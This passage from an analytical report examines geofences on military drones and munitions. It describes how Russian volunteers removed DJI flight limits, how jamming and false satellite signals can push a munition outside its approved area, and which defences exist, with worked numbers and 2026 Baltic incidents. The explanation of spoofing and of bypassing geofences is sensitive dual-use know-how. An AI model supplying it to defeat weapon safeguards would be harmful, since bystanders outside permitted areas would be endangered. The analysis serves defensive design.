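Shakirov found these numbers believable. Going from 100,000 drones in mid-August 2024 to 200,000 in early March 2025 would require about 500 a day, or one or two for each service centre. This shows only that the centres could have done the work. The group also had a reason to exaggerate, because it relied on a reputation for being useful to the army.

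Bendett relays a later figure of more than 400,000 from Russian military bloggers. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus* treats it only as an order of magnitude. At the spring 2025 rate of about 560 a day, the total would have reached 400,000 in late February 2026, so the figure roughly fits the earlier claims. But all of these claims come from the Russian side, so their agreement does not make them more reliable. It seems safe to say that Russians modified many tens of thousands of drones.

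In July 2025 somebody broke into the servers that supplied the laptops, displayed false messages on them and shut the system down. The developers said the firmware itself was intact and called the risk of hidden malicious code "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They still told the service centres to disconnect their laptops. Nobody claimed responsibility. Ukrainian military intelligence had said it took part in a similar attack on another Russian firmware project in February 2024, and Shakirov thought a Ukrainian agency was a reasonable guess this time too.

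He estimated that the interruption could delay 500 to 560 drones a day. Drones that already had the firmware could keep flying. The damage would have been far worse if the attackers had put their own version on the servers, because hundreds of service centres might then have installed it on drones bound for the front. Any army that distributes boundaries or firmware from one place makes it harder for a single unit to change its weapons, but risks an enemy altering all of them through that one place.

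### Drones that never had a limit

The simplest way to avoid a maker's limits is to build a drone without them. Hobbyists were building drones from standard parts and freely available software well before DJI introduced its zones. In 2015 one of Schneier's readers predicted that if makers ever locked their products properly, people elsewhere would design drones from ordinary parts and put the plans online. In 2017 Finisterre cited such drones in his own defense, arguing that he helped reckless pilots no more than a shop selling parts did.

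Home-built drones used to be a small part of the problem. A DJI drone hovers by itself, holds its camera steady and flies home when the battery runs low, while a home-built one usually takes far more skill to fly. Many people accepted DJI's limits because its drones were easy to use, and this gave DJI more influence over where they flew than the strength of the lock did.

Small attack drones based on racing models, often costing less than $500, became one of the main weapons on both sides of the war. They are built without no-fly zones, so their owners have none to remove. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million of them in 2025, 18 times the number of drones that the "1001" developers claimed to have modified by that May.

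A geofence on a weapon therefore restrains only forces that choose to install it. It cannot stop an armed group from building drones without one, so any argument for it must depend on its benefits to the army that uses it.

### What carries over to military weapons

An army has more reason to keep its own geofence in place than a DJI customer had. DJI set limits to protect people such as airline passengers and prison guards, and those limits prevented owners from making some flights. A commander who confines a munition to the north bank of a river does so partly to protect friendly troops and a nearby town, and usually wants the limit to hold. The army can also inspect its weapons, discipline a unit that alters them and refuse to issue more, whereas DJI could do little more than cancel a warranty.

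The exceptions are a captor, a rogue unit and a commander in a hurry, and they pose quite different problems.

For loitering munitions, the closest equivalent to an owner who removes a drone's limits is an enemy who captures an unexploded munition. The captor can take as long as the work requires, use a laboratory if necessary, and ignore the maker's updates. If the munition's approved area covers the captor's own positions, the captor must first remove that limit to use the munition against the side that launched it. Even a captor who fails to do so may learn where such munitions are not allowed to attack, and move troops there. However, most loitering munitions destroy themselves in use, so fewer intact ones are available to study than camera drones.

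Armies can also afford better locks. The reader who predicted home-built drones thought a robust limit would need cryptographic chips deep inside the motors and controls, similar to the locks in nuclear weapons, and that this would make consumer drones too expensive for all but a few specialists. The extra chips may be a reasonable expense in a munition that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but they would be much harder to justify in a $500 attack drone. They also add parts that can fail.

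A rogue unit keeps its weapons on hand, often for months, and may have technicians who know them well, but it would normally lack the army's authority to approve new software. The "1001" network suggests how it might get around that, because volunteers modified drones near the front, apparently on a large scale, without the maker's help. But the army tolerated that network, which was removing a foreign company's limits. A unit that removed its own army's limits would have to hide the change from inspectors, and could do so only if the army checked its munitions rarely or carelessly.

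The most common case is probably a commander in a hurry, who doesn't need to break anything. If moving the boundary takes an hour, the commander will ask for an override and has the rank to get one. DJI's drones similarly blocked Finisterre and the commercial pilots, who were not trying to fly anywhere illegal, and permission was slow to arrive. Some people in that position complained, and others paid $200 to have the limit removed.

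A military geofence that often blocks lawful attacks would put the same pressure to remove it on soldiers under fire. The army could reduce that pressure by drawing boundaries carefully and answering requests to change them within minutes. But if changes become that easy, units may start making them routinely, without checking again who is on the other side of the boundary. Recording every change in a log the unit cannot edit would at least let someone notice this.

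## How jamming and false satellite signals move a drone out of its area

Owners and captors need physical access to a drone to defeat its geofence, but an outside enemy can use radio to jam its satellite receiver or send it false signals. The geofence still works as designed, but the position it uses is missing or false.

### How a receiver finds its position

Every navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and continuously broadcasts its position and the time the signal left. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so the signal from one directly overhead takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny timing errors produce large position errors.

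The receiver's own clock is far too cheap for this. If it is wrong by a thousandth of a second, every distance is wrong by 300 kilometres. But the clock is wrong by the same amount for every satellite, so the receiver can treat the error as one more unknown. For each satellite:

measured distance = true distance + c × clock error

Here c is the speed of light. The receiver must solve for four unknowns, three position coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

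A one-dimensional example shows why an inaccurate clock doesn't affect the calculated position. Two transmitters stand 30 kilometres apart at the ends of a straight road and send their signals at the same instant. A drone above the road receives the western signal 20 microseconds after the eastern one. Radio signals travel 6 kilometres in that time, so the drone is 6 kilometres farther from the western transmitter. If x is its distance in kilometres from the western end, x − (30 − x) = 6, so x = 18. The result would be the same if the drone's clock were an hour slow, because the calculation uses only the difference between the two arrival times.

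Suppose a counterfeit western signal replaces the real one and arrives 10 microseconds later. The gap grows to 30 microseconds, or 9 kilometres, and x becomes 19.5. The receiver places the drone 1.5 kilometres too far east, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. A receiver that tracks more than four satellites can detect when one signal is inconsistent with the rest. This check fails if someone imitates the whole set consistently, because all the signals then give the same false position.

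Real satellite signals are easy to overpower because they are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A satellite transmits its civilian signal with a few tens of watts, spread over more than a third of the Earth's surface. An ordinary antenna on the ground collects roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, which is less than the receiver's own background noise. The receiver can pick out the signal only because it is programmed to detect the signal's repeating pattern. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away, about a thousand times closer than the satellite, needs only a millionth of the power to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver.

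*Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (Kumar, Kasbekar and Maity, 2022) gives two further reasons why civilian GPS is vulnerable. The system's technical description is public, which allowed thousands of companies to build receivers but also allows others to imitate the signal. The basic civilian signal also contains nothing that proves a satellite sent it, although newer services have started to add such proof. Armed forces use encrypted signals with a secret pattern that an outsider would find extremely hard to imitate. Encryption doesn't make those signals stronger, so an enemy can still jam them.

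### What a missing position does

A jammed receiver usually stops reporting a position, so the geofence has nothing to compare with the boundary. The drone's movement then depends on its preset default response and the wind. A winged munition that holds a steady bank flies in circles relative to the air, so it drifts with the wind. If the river munition is circling at the centre of its rectangle, two kilometres from the southern edge, a north wind of 10 metres per second carries it across that edge in 200 seconds.

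A jammed drone may also fall. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports that jamming brought down 46 drones during a show in Hong Kong. A drone that falls stays close to where it was, which may do less or more harm than leaving the area, depending on who is underneath.

Weaker jamming can be harder for a geofence to handle than strong jamming, because the receiver still computes a position but the noise makes it less accurate. A safety margin that allows for an error of 5 metres is too small once the error has grown to 50 metres, and the geofence will not detect the larger error unless it reads the receiver's estimate of its accuracy.

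If a munition keeps flying after it loses its position fix, a jammer can disable its geofence. Ending the flight is much safer for people outside the permitted area, but it lets a jammer make a whole salvo fail, as does keeping the warhead unarmed.

### What a false position does

Spoofing can cause a breach as well as hide one. Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad (2019), in *Drones in Distress*, point out that a false location moves the drone only indirectly, by changing the position from which it steers. The autopilot corrects an error that does not exist, and the correction carries the drone off course.

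Coordinates show how this happens in the earlier example, where false signals shift the river munition's computed position three kilometres north. Suppose its orders are to circle at the centre of the rectangle, at (3, 2). The autopilot finds the munition too far north and flies south until the computed position is back at (3, 2). The true position is then (3, −1), a kilometre south of the approved area. In general:

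true position = intended position − false shift

The geofence receives the coordinates (3, 2), which are two kilometres inside the nearest edge. The false signals that pushed the munition out of its area therefore also prevent the geofence from detecting that it left.

Eldosouky and colleagues distinguish overt from covert spoofers. An overt spoofer can impose any position, but the drone may detect the attack. A covert spoofer has to track the drone accurately and keep each change small enough to pass the drone's fault checks. In the paper's mathematical model, the spoofer wants to capture the drone at a chosen place, and in some situations no permitted change sends it exactly there. A spoofer who only wants to divert the drone has a much easier task.

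False signals can also trigger a geofence that the drone has not breached, by making its receiver report a position on the wrong side of the boundary. This is easier with a keep-in area than with a keep-out area, because almost every position on Earth lies outside a 24-square-kilometre rectangle, whereas a keep-out geofence is triggered only if the false position falls inside it. Kumar and colleagues mention that drones rely on satellite positions both to observe no-fly zones and to fly home. While DJI still enforced its zones, a false position at an airport would probably have kept its drones on the ground, wherever they really were. In most countries the same signals would now produce only a warning.

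When false signals make a munition appear to have left its area, the geofence's response may send it out. Suppose the munition is at (5, 2), inside the rectangle, and false signals put it at (−1, 2), a kilometre beyond the western edge. The geofence directs it back to the centre, four kilometres east of the computed position. The munition flies four kilometres east from its true position and ends up at (9, 2), three kilometres beyond the eastern edge. A geofence that makes the munition circle or break off would do less damage here than one that tries to return it to the centre.

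A false position inside the area endangers bystanders outside it, while a false position outside the area mostly means that the army loses a weapon, provided the munition responds safely. An enemy defending a bridge may not care which happens, as long as the munition doesn't reach the bridge.

### Experiments on drones and receivers

The debate about spoofing drones began in December 2011, when Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators and then fed it false coordinates, so that it landed in Iran as though it were arriving at its base in Afghanistan. Nobody outside the two governments could check this account. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called the Iranian claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. They also reported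 a conjecture that the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian signals when it lost the military ones, which could have let Iran spoof it without breaking the encryption.

The same three researchers, from the University of Texas, wanted to find out whether a civilian drone could be spoofed. The US Department of Homeland Security invited them to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where they ran the trial on June 19, 2012. Their target was the university's small unmanned helicopter, an unmodified aircraft of a kind that police forces used. It hovered autonomously at about 60 feet, roughly 620 metres from the transmitter, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) gives the distance as about a kilometre.

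The false signals made the receiver report that the helicopter was rising, so the autopilot compensated by dropping it sharply. The team did this in each of its last three demonstrations. Across these flights and an earlier trial on campus, the team achieved short-term control in all three dimensions.

The helicopter fell even though it took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height. Its software still used GPS vertical speed to predict the height between altimeter readings, and the false signals corrupted that prediction. A geofence with a second source of position could easily fail in the same way. Engineers would have to trace every path by which satellite data can reach the final estimate, including paths that look harmless.

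Shepard and colleagues stressed that a spoofed drone is hard to guide, though easy to crash. To guide it, the spoofer has to make the steering decisions the autopilot would normally make, and must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. Pushing a munition out of a rectangular geofence is probably closer to the easy case, since any point outside will do.

The researchers recommended that non-recreational civilian drones weighing more than 18 pounds be required to have spoof-resistant navigation before flying in American airspace. Their own helicopter, which they had just forced down, weighed about 10 pounds, so the rule would not have covered it. A weight threshold addresses the danger of a falling drone better than the danger of where it goes or what it carries.

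Much of the later evidence also comes from convenient targets like the hovering helicopter. Kumar and colleagues reviewed seven studies that had successfully spoofed drones and found that most of the drones were hovering or stationary, and that several of the tests took place indoors, without the real signals. These results show that receivers accept false signals, but they are weaker evidence that spoofing would work on a munition crossing a river at 50 metres per second with a full view of the sky.

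Kumar and colleagues tested whether a simple form of spoofing would work as a defence against unwanted drones. On the outskirts of Madurai, in southern India, they broadcast false satellite signals for places in Mumbai, about 1,200 kilometres away, to four Android phones and a DJI Mavic 2 Pro. Outdoors, three of the four phones accepted a fixed false position, and two accepted a moving one. The fourth phone rejected every false signal, indoors and outdoors. The researchers attributed this to its chip, which can check its position and time against the mobile phone network.

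One phone had accepted the move to Mumbai in less than a minute, which would require a speed of more than 20 kilometres per second. A check that compared the new position with the last one would have caught the error. A geofence that confines a drone to a small area would also have reacted to the jump, but it could not have distinguished a real move from a false signal. To hide a breach, an attacker has to supply a false position that is both inside the area and believable, which is harder than anything done to the phones.

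The DJI drone did not accept the false signals, but its controller did because it got its position from a phone. The app then showed the pilot in Mumbai and the drone in Madurai. Studies up to late 2020 had spoofed DJI drones, so Kumar and colleagues assumed that the company had since added protection in an update, but they couldn't find out what it was. The result shows that not every civilian drone will follow any false signal. However, they tested only one model against one simple form of spoofing, and they expected more capable equipment to defeat some of the defences they had met.

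### Small errors in a swarm

A position error of 5 or 10 metres hardly matters to a single drone's geofence, because ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by that much and the designer can add the distance to the safety margin. According to Yao and colleagues, most defences against spoofing ignore errors of this size for the same reason. Such errors can do far more damage in a swarm, where each drone steers partly by the positions its neighbours report.

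Yao and colleagues simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones flying past an obstacle to a destination. They gave one drone a false position and used a program to search for cases in which this harmed the others. They tested two published methods of controlling a swarm, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, and ran 100 missions for each combination. The table gives the share of missions in which the program found at least one harmful case.

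| Drones in the swarm | Vicsek, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m error | Olfati-Saber, 5 m error | Olfati-Saber, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Each drone tries to reach the destination, avoid collisions and stay in formation, and these goals can conflict. When one drone's reported position shifts, its neighbours move to restore the formation. Under the Vicsek method, which gives formation more weight, this can make a neighbour hit the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber method prioritises avoiding collisions, but a drone may then stop in front of the obstacle and another may run into it. The drone with the false position need not hit anything in either case, so an investigator who examined only the wreckage might never suspect it.

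These percentages measure how often a determined search finds a weakness, not the chance that a real swarm will crash. The attacker in the simulation knew the swarm's route, its control method and the obstacle's location. The simulation had no wind or sensor noise, and the false shift stayed constant. Real noise might break up some of the patterns that led to collisions, or create others.

The same team's earlier version of the search program found no harmful cases under the Olfati-Saber method. The improved version found them in at least 61% of missions for every size of swarm and error. An army that tested its swarm with the earlier version would have missed this vulnerability.

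The study examines collisions and does not measure whether drones leave an approved area. A geofence might help the neighbouring drones. Their own positions are correct, so a check on each drone would detect the boundary even while the formation was pulling the drone across it. This works only if staying inside the boundary takes priority over keeping formation, and if the drone can turn away without hitting the one beside it. The check would not help the drone with the false position, but that drone is only 5 or 10 metres from where it should be.

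### The Baltic incursions of 2026

In 2026, Ukrainian military drones repeatedly strayed into Finland and the three Baltic states, all NATO members, while Ukraine was attacking ports and refineries in north-western Russia. On March 25 one struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Two more came down in Estonia on March 31, one in Lake Peipus. On May 7 a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On May 19 a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot one down over Estonia. This was the first time an allied jet had shot down a drone believed to be Ukrainian, Livingstone reported in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026). The next day a drone alert in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, sent people to shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament.

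Lithuania blamed Russian spoofing. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of the country's communications regulator, said on May 26 that Russia had 36 spoofing antennae in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He said they had a range of up to 450 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026). He also said the interference was occasional when it began around the 2023 NATO summit in Vilnius, but had since become permanent. Russia has regularly denied such accusations.

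Interference near Kaliningrad degrades Lithuania's mobile networks, and it spikes during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. During those spikes, online bus timetables in the port of Klaipėda stop working because the operator tracks its buses by GPS. The timing suggests that Russia turns up the interference to protect itself from the drones.

Kuliesius did not explain how Lithuania had measured the 450 kilometres, and the figure cannot apply equally to every receiver. Satellite navigation uses frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them. For a transmitter h₁ metres up and a receiver h₂ metres up, the greatest distance in kilometres is roughly:

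d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

An airliner at 10,000 metres can receive a signal from a transmitter on a 50-metre mast up to about 440 kilometres away, close to the Lithuanian figure. The range falls to about 210 kilometres for a drone at 2,000 metres and about 70 kilometres for one at 100 metres. Kaliningrad's transmitters could therefore disturb airliners over much of the region, but they could hardly have reached a low-flying drone near the Russian border with Estonia, though a transmitter closer to the drone's route could have.

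Drones continued to stray in the second half of the year. On July 28, Finland closed part of its airspace and restricted shipping off its southern coast near Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland closes airspace, restricts maritime traffic near Russia over drone risk* (2026). On the night before November 11, at least four drones entered Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia, where the port area of Ust-Luga caught fire. All three Baltic countries told some of their people to take shelter, including residents of Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). No injuries were reported.

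Ukrainian interference may have had the same effect on a Russian drone. NATO jets shot down a Russian Gerbera over Lithuania on the night of September 15, and President Gitanas Nausėda said Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently pushed it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). Both armies have good reason to divert incoming drones from their targets, but they can't be sure where the drones will go.

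### How often drones strayed, and why

In early December Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, reported that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days and that six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The incidents listed in the article account for only five of those six. Most of the drones stayed for a few minutes.

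Herem compared the 39 entries with the "thousands" of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia in the same period. The share that strayed into Estonia would be about 2% if there were 2,000 flights and about 0.5% if there were 8,000. The true share may be higher, because Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only some of the time. In one case the authorities found wreckage near the village of Aakre without knowing when the drone had arrived. The tally also leaves out drones that strayed only into Latvia, Lithuania, Finland or unintended parts of Russia.

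Even the lower rate would trouble a commander who used many drones. Among 200 flights, a 0.5% rate gives a 63% chance of at least one stray, and a 2% rate gives a 98% chance. However, the river munition flies a few dozen kilometres at most, while these drones flew many hundreds, so its rate could be very different. The calculation also treats each flight as independent, but the real entries were bunched, with an average of more than three on each of the 12 days, as one would expect if the same jammer or planning mistake affected several drones at once.

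Livingstone, relaying Lithuania's position, gave spoofing as the cause. Six months later, Herem was more cautious, listing as possible causes human or technical errors in setting the routes and the effects of Russian air defences, both electronic and physical. He had no confirmed explanation for one drone that entered Estonia near the village of Krabi on November 11 after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately planned routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem said the surviving drone parts contained no evidence that it had.

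His caution seems right, because a small error can take a drone far off course. Ust-Luga is only about 30 kilometres from Estonia, and a drone from Ukraine has to fly more than 800 kilometres to reach it. Over that distance, a drone that loses its satellite signals and holds a heading two degrees off will end up about 28 kilometres off course. A mistyped waypoint or a piece of shrapnel in a control surface can cause an error of the same size.

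It is also unclear how much Russia was steering the drones rather than just disturbing them. Shepard and colleagues found that guiding a spoofed drone requires knowing its true position precisely at all times. Russia may have known this for some drones that its radars were tracking. But strong false signals broadcast across a region would scatter drones without anyone choosing where they went. The chimney and oil depot incidents were probably accidents of this kind, though the public evidence does not rule out deliberate steering.

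Neither Herem's account nor Livingstone's describes a geofence on these drones, so the incursions show how drones stray but not how geofences fail. If Ukraine had loaded Estonia as a keep-out area, the geofence could have caught many of the route-setting mistakes, because a drone following a wrong waypoint still has its correct position. It would not have stopped a drone whose false position was in Russia, and neither would a self-destruct mechanism triggered by position. For a jammed drone, the outcome would have depended on its default response to losing the satellite signal. A drone with shrapnel in its tail might have detected the border correctly but been unable to turn.

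Investigators could separate these causes if they had the drones' flight records. Drones with the same faulty route would cross the border at the same place on different nights, with or without interference. Spoofed drones would shift together while the interference was strong, but their records would show a normal flight to the target. Physical damage would affect drones one at a time. Estonia's tally does not group the 39 entries by cause, so it is unclear how many a geofence could have prevented.

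## How a drone can know where it is when satellite signals cannot be trusted

A geofence can work under spoofing only if it has a position the enemy cannot falsify or a reliable warning that the position may be false. Engineers can protect the satellite signals, check them against other sensors, or navigate without them. Each method adds weight, adds cost or restricts where the drone can fly, and a small munition can tolerate little of any of these.

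### Signals that prove where they came from

Encryption protects best against forgery because an enemy without the secret key cannot imitate the signal. A munition that locks on to M-code, the US military's newest encrypted GPS signal, is therefore measuring a signal that a satellite really sent.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, point out that an enemy can receive genuine satellite signals, including encrypted ones, and retransmit them late. The delay falsifies the drone's measured distances to the satellites without the enemy having to break the encryption.

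M-code has also been slow to arrive. Development began in 1999, the first satellite able to broadcast it went up in 2005, and the Pentagon hoped to start using it across the services in 2009. By July 2026 the Army had fielded nearly 4,000 receivers, while the US armed forces may need up to a million, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026). In October the Government Accountability Office put full deployment of secure receivers at 2049 or later, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026). RNTF's *OCX Replacement, Reviving R-GPS* (2026) reports that the new ground control system meant to provide the full M-code service has collapsed.

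The US Army plans to fit M-code to only one type of uncrewed aircraft, the Gray Eagle, which has a wingspan of about 17 metres. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that small drones will "require other solutions" because of limits on size, weight and power. A smaller receiver that could suit guided munitions is still in development, according to *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). An army that uses it will have to plan for the enemy recovering unexploded munitions with secret keys inside.

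Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, lets civilians authenticate its navigation messages without storing a secret in the receiver. Its satellites attach a short code to the messages and publish the key to that code only later. The receiver stores the message and code, then uses the key to check that they match. A forger cannot compute the code before the key is public, and by then the receiver no longer accepts new messages that rely on that key. The receiver therefore needs a trustworthy clock, accurate to within five minutes, when it starts up. It also needs a public key downloaded in advance.

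Galileo's navigation message authentication service became operational on July 24, 2025, and is free to use. It helps receivers detect spoofing but does not prevent it or protect against jamming, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*.

It also authenticates only the message, which contains the satellite's orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver uses the signal's arrival time to calculate its distance from the satellite, so replaying a genuine message a millionth of a second late still adds 300 metres. Part of Galileo's signal is unpredictable, which makes such replays harder but not impossible.

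A second Galileo service will authenticate the distance measurement itself. The satellites encrypt another of their signals, and users download files containing pieces of its pattern. These files are locked with keys that the satellites release later. Testing began on December 3, 2025, and the operator planned to encrypt the signal on nearly all its satellites during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. A crew could presumably load the files into a munition before launch, giving a cheap weapon much of what M-code offers without a secret key on board.

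Authentication does not protect a receiver against jamming. It lets the receiver reject a false position, but the munition then has no position. That is still a large gain for a geofence, which can at least respond to a missing position.

More powerful satellite signals would help against jamming. DOT&E describes future GPS satellites that can concentrate M-code on one region. Because a jammer's signal weakens with the square of distance, a satellite signal 100 times stronger would cut the jammer's range to a tenth, for example from 50 kilometres to five. The jammer would still protect targets close to it.

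### Antennas that reject signals by direction

Satellites are overhead and most jammers are on the ground, so an antenna that can distinguish directions can suppress the jamming and keep the satellite signals. Suppose two small antennas sit half a wavelength apart, about 9.5 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal. A signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same instant, so adding their outputs doubles it. A jamming signal that arrives along the line between them reaches the second antenna half a cycle after the first, so its peaks at one antenna coincide with its troughs at the other and the sum is zero.

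Real arrays adjust the timing and strength of each antenna's output, so they can cancel signals from whatever direction the jammer is in. An array of n antennas can cancel up to n − 1 separate jammers, so a square of four can cancel three and a common layout of seven can cancel six. The enemy can respond by using more jammers.

An antenna array can also expose spoofing by comparing the directions signals come from. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, but if one transmitter imitates eight satellites, all eight signals come from the same direction. This check doesn't depend on encryption or on how well the enemy has copied the signals, though it is weaker against several transmitters in different places.

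Size is the main obstacle to using antenna arrays on small drones. A seven-antenna array at half-wavelength spacing measures 19 centimetres between the centres of its outer antennas, wider than the body of many small munitions. It also needs a separate receiving channel for each antenna and enough computing power to combine the signals. Zeng and colleagues found that arrays are common on military drones, including the Gray Eagle, but list large arrays among the defences that smaller drones struggle to carry.

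A simpler option is a metal shield around a single antenna, which blocks signals from near the horizon. The shield works less well when a winged aircraft banks to turn. In a 30-degree bank, the horizon on the side of the lowered wing rises 30 degrees above the plane of the antenna and may come into view over the shield. A munition turning back from its boundary could therefore be most exposed to a jammer when an accurate position is most important.

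### Checking satellites against other sensors

Most drones already carry accelerometers, gyroscopes, a compass and a pressure sensor for height, so checking satellite positions against these sensors requires little more than software. The software predicts the drone's position from its last position and measured motion, and rejects a new satellite position if it is further from the prediction than ordinary errors could explain. This easily catches a sudden jump, such as the phone's false move to Mumbai.

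Checking satellite positions against inertial sensors is much weaker against a gradual shift. Inertial sensors drift, and the software uses satellite positions to correct them. If a false position moves slowly enough, the software cannot distinguish the discrepancy from drift, so it adjusts the inertial estimate to match the false position. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on a road vehicle in which other researchers shifted the computed position by 157 metres in 100 seconds while staying within the limits of such a check. In another study, researchers turned a drone's heading by about one degree over 11 minutes without triggering an alarm.

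A false shift growing at about 1.6 metres per second, as in the vehicle experiment, would reach two kilometres in roughly 21 minutes. The river munition has approval to fly for two hours. However, the researchers designed their false signals for the navigation system they were attacking, and an enemy may know much less about a munition that has just appeared over the river.

A stricter check of the satellite position against a second source catches more spoofing but also rejects more genuine positions, for instance in gusty wind or when signals reflect off a hillside. When the two sources disagree, the software cannot tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. With three independent sources it can use the two that agree, but small drones rarely carry three that can each measure position over a long flight.

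### How inertial navigation drifts

No transmitter can jam or falsify inertial navigation. It starts from a known position and speed, then adds up measured acceleration to update the speed and, from that, the position. Any constant error in the measured acceleration therefore accumulates in both the speed and the position.

Suppose the accelerometer reads too high by b. After t seconds the computed speed is wrong by bt. The speed error has grown steadily from zero, so its average over that time is bt/2, and multiplying by t gives the position error:

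error = ½bt²

An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.0098 m/s², a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, puts a drone's estimated position off by about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten, because the position error grows with the square of time. Even a drone with a perfect accelerometer can have an error of this size. If its estimate of which way is down is off by only 0.06 degrees, it counts about a thousandth of gravity as sideways acceleration.

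Gyroscopes measure the drone's tilt, and their errors make the position error grow even faster. If a gyroscope drifts at a constant rate ω, in radians per second, the tilt error and the false acceleration it causes both grow in proportion to time. Adding up that acceleration over time gives a false speed, and adding up the speed gives a position error of gωt³/6. For a drift of ten degrees an hour, the position error is 17 metres after one minute and around 17 kilometres after ten.

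A geofence's margin must be widened by this uncertainty on every side. The table shows the effect of accelerometer error alone on the original river rectangle, which measures six by four kilometres, with 500 metres of turning room.

| Minutes without a trusted position | Possible error | Margin on each side | Usable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 500 m | 15.0 km² |
| 1 | 18 m | 518 m | 14.7 km² |
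| 3 | 159 m | 659 m | 12.6 km² |
| 5 | 441 m | 941 m | 8.7 km² |
| 7 | 864 m | 1,364 m | 4.2 km² |
| 9 | 1,429 m | 1,929 m | 0.3 km² |

After about nine and a quarter minutes, the margins from north and south meet in the middle, and there is no longer any position from which the munition is certain to stay inside the rectangle. An accelerometer with a quarter of the error would only about double that time. A larger approved area would also help, but the commander would have to vouch for more ground.

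The software can estimate much of the sensor error while satellite signals are good and subtract it afterwards, so a well-calibrated drone may drift far less than the table shows. But if the signals were already false during calibration, the correction would be wrong too. One remedy is to run a second inertial estimate that ignores satellites after launch. If false signals shifted the drone's apparent position by 1.6 metres per second, the shift would exceed the drift in the table for about five minutes, counting accelerometer error alone. The second estimate could expose the shift during that time but not later.

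A cheap airspeed sensor and compass can also be used to estimate position, but they measure motion relative to the air. If the software's wind estimate is accurate to within two metres per second, the position error grows by up to 120 metres a minute, or 1.2 kilometres in ten minutes. This error is larger than the accelerometer's at first but smaller by the end of the ten minutes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that inertial and visual navigation can support drones in the short term, but that only satellites provide precise absolute positions over long periods.

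### Matching the ground to a stored map

A drone can correct its drift by recognising the ground below it. *SWA-PF* (2025) describes several ways of comparing a live camera image with stored satellite pictures. Template matching slides the image across the map and compares pixels to find the best fit. Feature matching picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a roof, and looks for the same points on the map. Newer methods train a neural network to mark the most likely position.

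Researchers have reported different accuracies, partly because they tested different tasks. *SatFix* (2026) tested localization from a single image taken at a slant. Across 45,306 images, the median error was 46 metres and the mean was 82 metres. Only 17% of the estimated positions were within 10 metres of the true position, and about a third were more than 100 metres off. The other methods in the comparison were less accurate.

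A camera that points almost straight down and follows the drone's motion from image to image can do far better. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) reports an average error of 5.9 metres over 55 kilometres of flight around Austin, Texas, using public maps. The flights covered 22.4 square kilometres of mapped ground, nearly the size of the river rectangle. An operator supplied the rough starting position. The researchers processed the recorded flights afterwards, so they did not test whether delays would matter in the air.

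*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) describes a program that matches the layout of buildings instead of their appearance. The program links neighbouring buildings into triangles, then compares the triangles' angles and sizes and the buildings' shapes with a database of building outlines. It found the right place on all seven test flights, flown at a height of about 100 metres, when searching an area of 254 square kilometres. When the search area grew to 452 square kilometres, it failed on two flights and located the other five with final errors of 8 to 41 metres.

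A search area that large could easily cover the position error from ten minutes of the accelerometer drift in the table, so matching buildings could correct the position of a munition that had been flying without any outside reference. But the program detected at least 30 buildings on every flight, and usually around 100. An area with only a few farms has far fewer buildings to match, and shelling may have destroyed some of the buildings in the database.

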